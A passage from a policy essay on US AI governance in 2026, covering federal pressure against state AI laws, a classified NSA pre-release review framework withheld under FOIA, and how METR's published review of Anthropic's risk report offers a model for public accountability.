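The federal government has tried to limit state laws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, though that law concerns algorithmic discrimination, not disclosure about catastrophic risks. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft in June 2026 proposed a federal framework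 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that, as of July, Congress had failed to pass any comprehensive AI safety legislation.

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their disclosure rules, companies would be required to tell the public less, however capable their models were.

### The unpublished American framework

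The US government has arranged to learn more about unreleased models while telling the public very little about the arrangement. President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

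Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They also work with the government to choose those partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

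Officials finished the framework for this scheme around the end of July. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they would show it only to participating companies, leaving policymakers, researchers and allied governments to guess how it worked. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

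The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. It also says the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, so the public has no reason to trust the administration blindly.

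The two sides reached an agreement in September, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its letter of October 30. The government had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld all of them:

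- the framework itself, which is seven pages long
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, that name partners cleared for early access

The letter said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the government could not reasonably release any part of the records. It also cited business secrets and the confidentiality of advice to the president.

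The reviews are also secret. VandeHei reported in Axios on December 6 that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew and sometimes delays them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but didn't name them or say how many. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and found it unclear why the government hid it, but he called the government's general approach "smart, proactive thinking".

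Much of this rests on one journalist's unnamed sources, but the government has been reticent elsewhere too. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, indicated that the agency was talking to frontier companies, but he didn't identify them or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model (Defense One, 2026). Lawfare reported that in May the Commerce Department's testing centre took down a web page announcing voluntary agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

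The scheme also may not be truly voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that it amounted to compulsory approval in practice, citing the government's intervention against Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6.

Access before release still misses models that a company uses only internally. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants companies to disclose any sufficiently capable system to the government, whatever its stage of development. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University warning that barriers to release don't address the risks of internal use. Such barriers also lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts can't examine. Private disclosure to the government can therefore delay disclosure to everyone else.

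### Whether the public can judge a private review

Critics object that private disclosure only shares the secret with a slightly larger group, whose members the public must then trust. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor pointed out that governments don't use secret methods to approve drugs or test car safety.

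The objection is right about the American framework. The NSA has the expertise to review models and long experience of keeping secrets, two of the qualities that Kolt and colleagues wanted in a government recipient. They also wanted independence, which the NSA may lack. It breaks codes and gathers intelligence, so it may itself want some of the abilities it assesses. If it delays a model for a bad reason, or approves one it should have stopped, the public cannot find out.

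Semafor replied that the government has little to hide, because AI testing methods are at an early stage, as aviation safety was in the 1920s. That may explain why the framework is only seven pages long, but it's a poor reason to keep it secret, since officials with immature methods have more to learn from outside criticism.

METR's reviews are a better answer to the objection. Although the public couldn't read the five missing passages, it could read METR's criteria, its disagreements with Anthropic, the details of its confidentiality agreement and its opinion of each redaction. People still had to trust METR, but they could use this information to judge it, and could have noticed if later events contradicted what it said.

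The weakest part of that arrangement was Anthropic's right to veto publication. Suppose companies produce 100 risk reports, of which 10 are seriously misleading, and METR or a similar group reviews 50, including 5 of the misleading ones. The reviewers detect 4 of those 5 and wrongly criticise none of the others. If they can publish freely, readers learn about all 4. If companies veto those 4 reviews and nobody knows the reviews took place, readers can't distinguish the 4 reports from the 50 that no one reviewed. Of those 54 reports, 9 (17%) are misleading.

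Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so readers expecting the review would have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed it. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

The US government could adopt much of this without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish its review procedure, the legal authority for it, and the number of models it has reviewed and delayed. A statement that the NSA had reviewed 12 models and delayed 3, for example, would not help an attacker. The government has good reason to keep its test questions classified, because developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. It may also have reason to hide which organisations have early access to powerful hacking tools, since spies would target those organisations.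 An independent inspector with a security clearance could check whatever isn't published.
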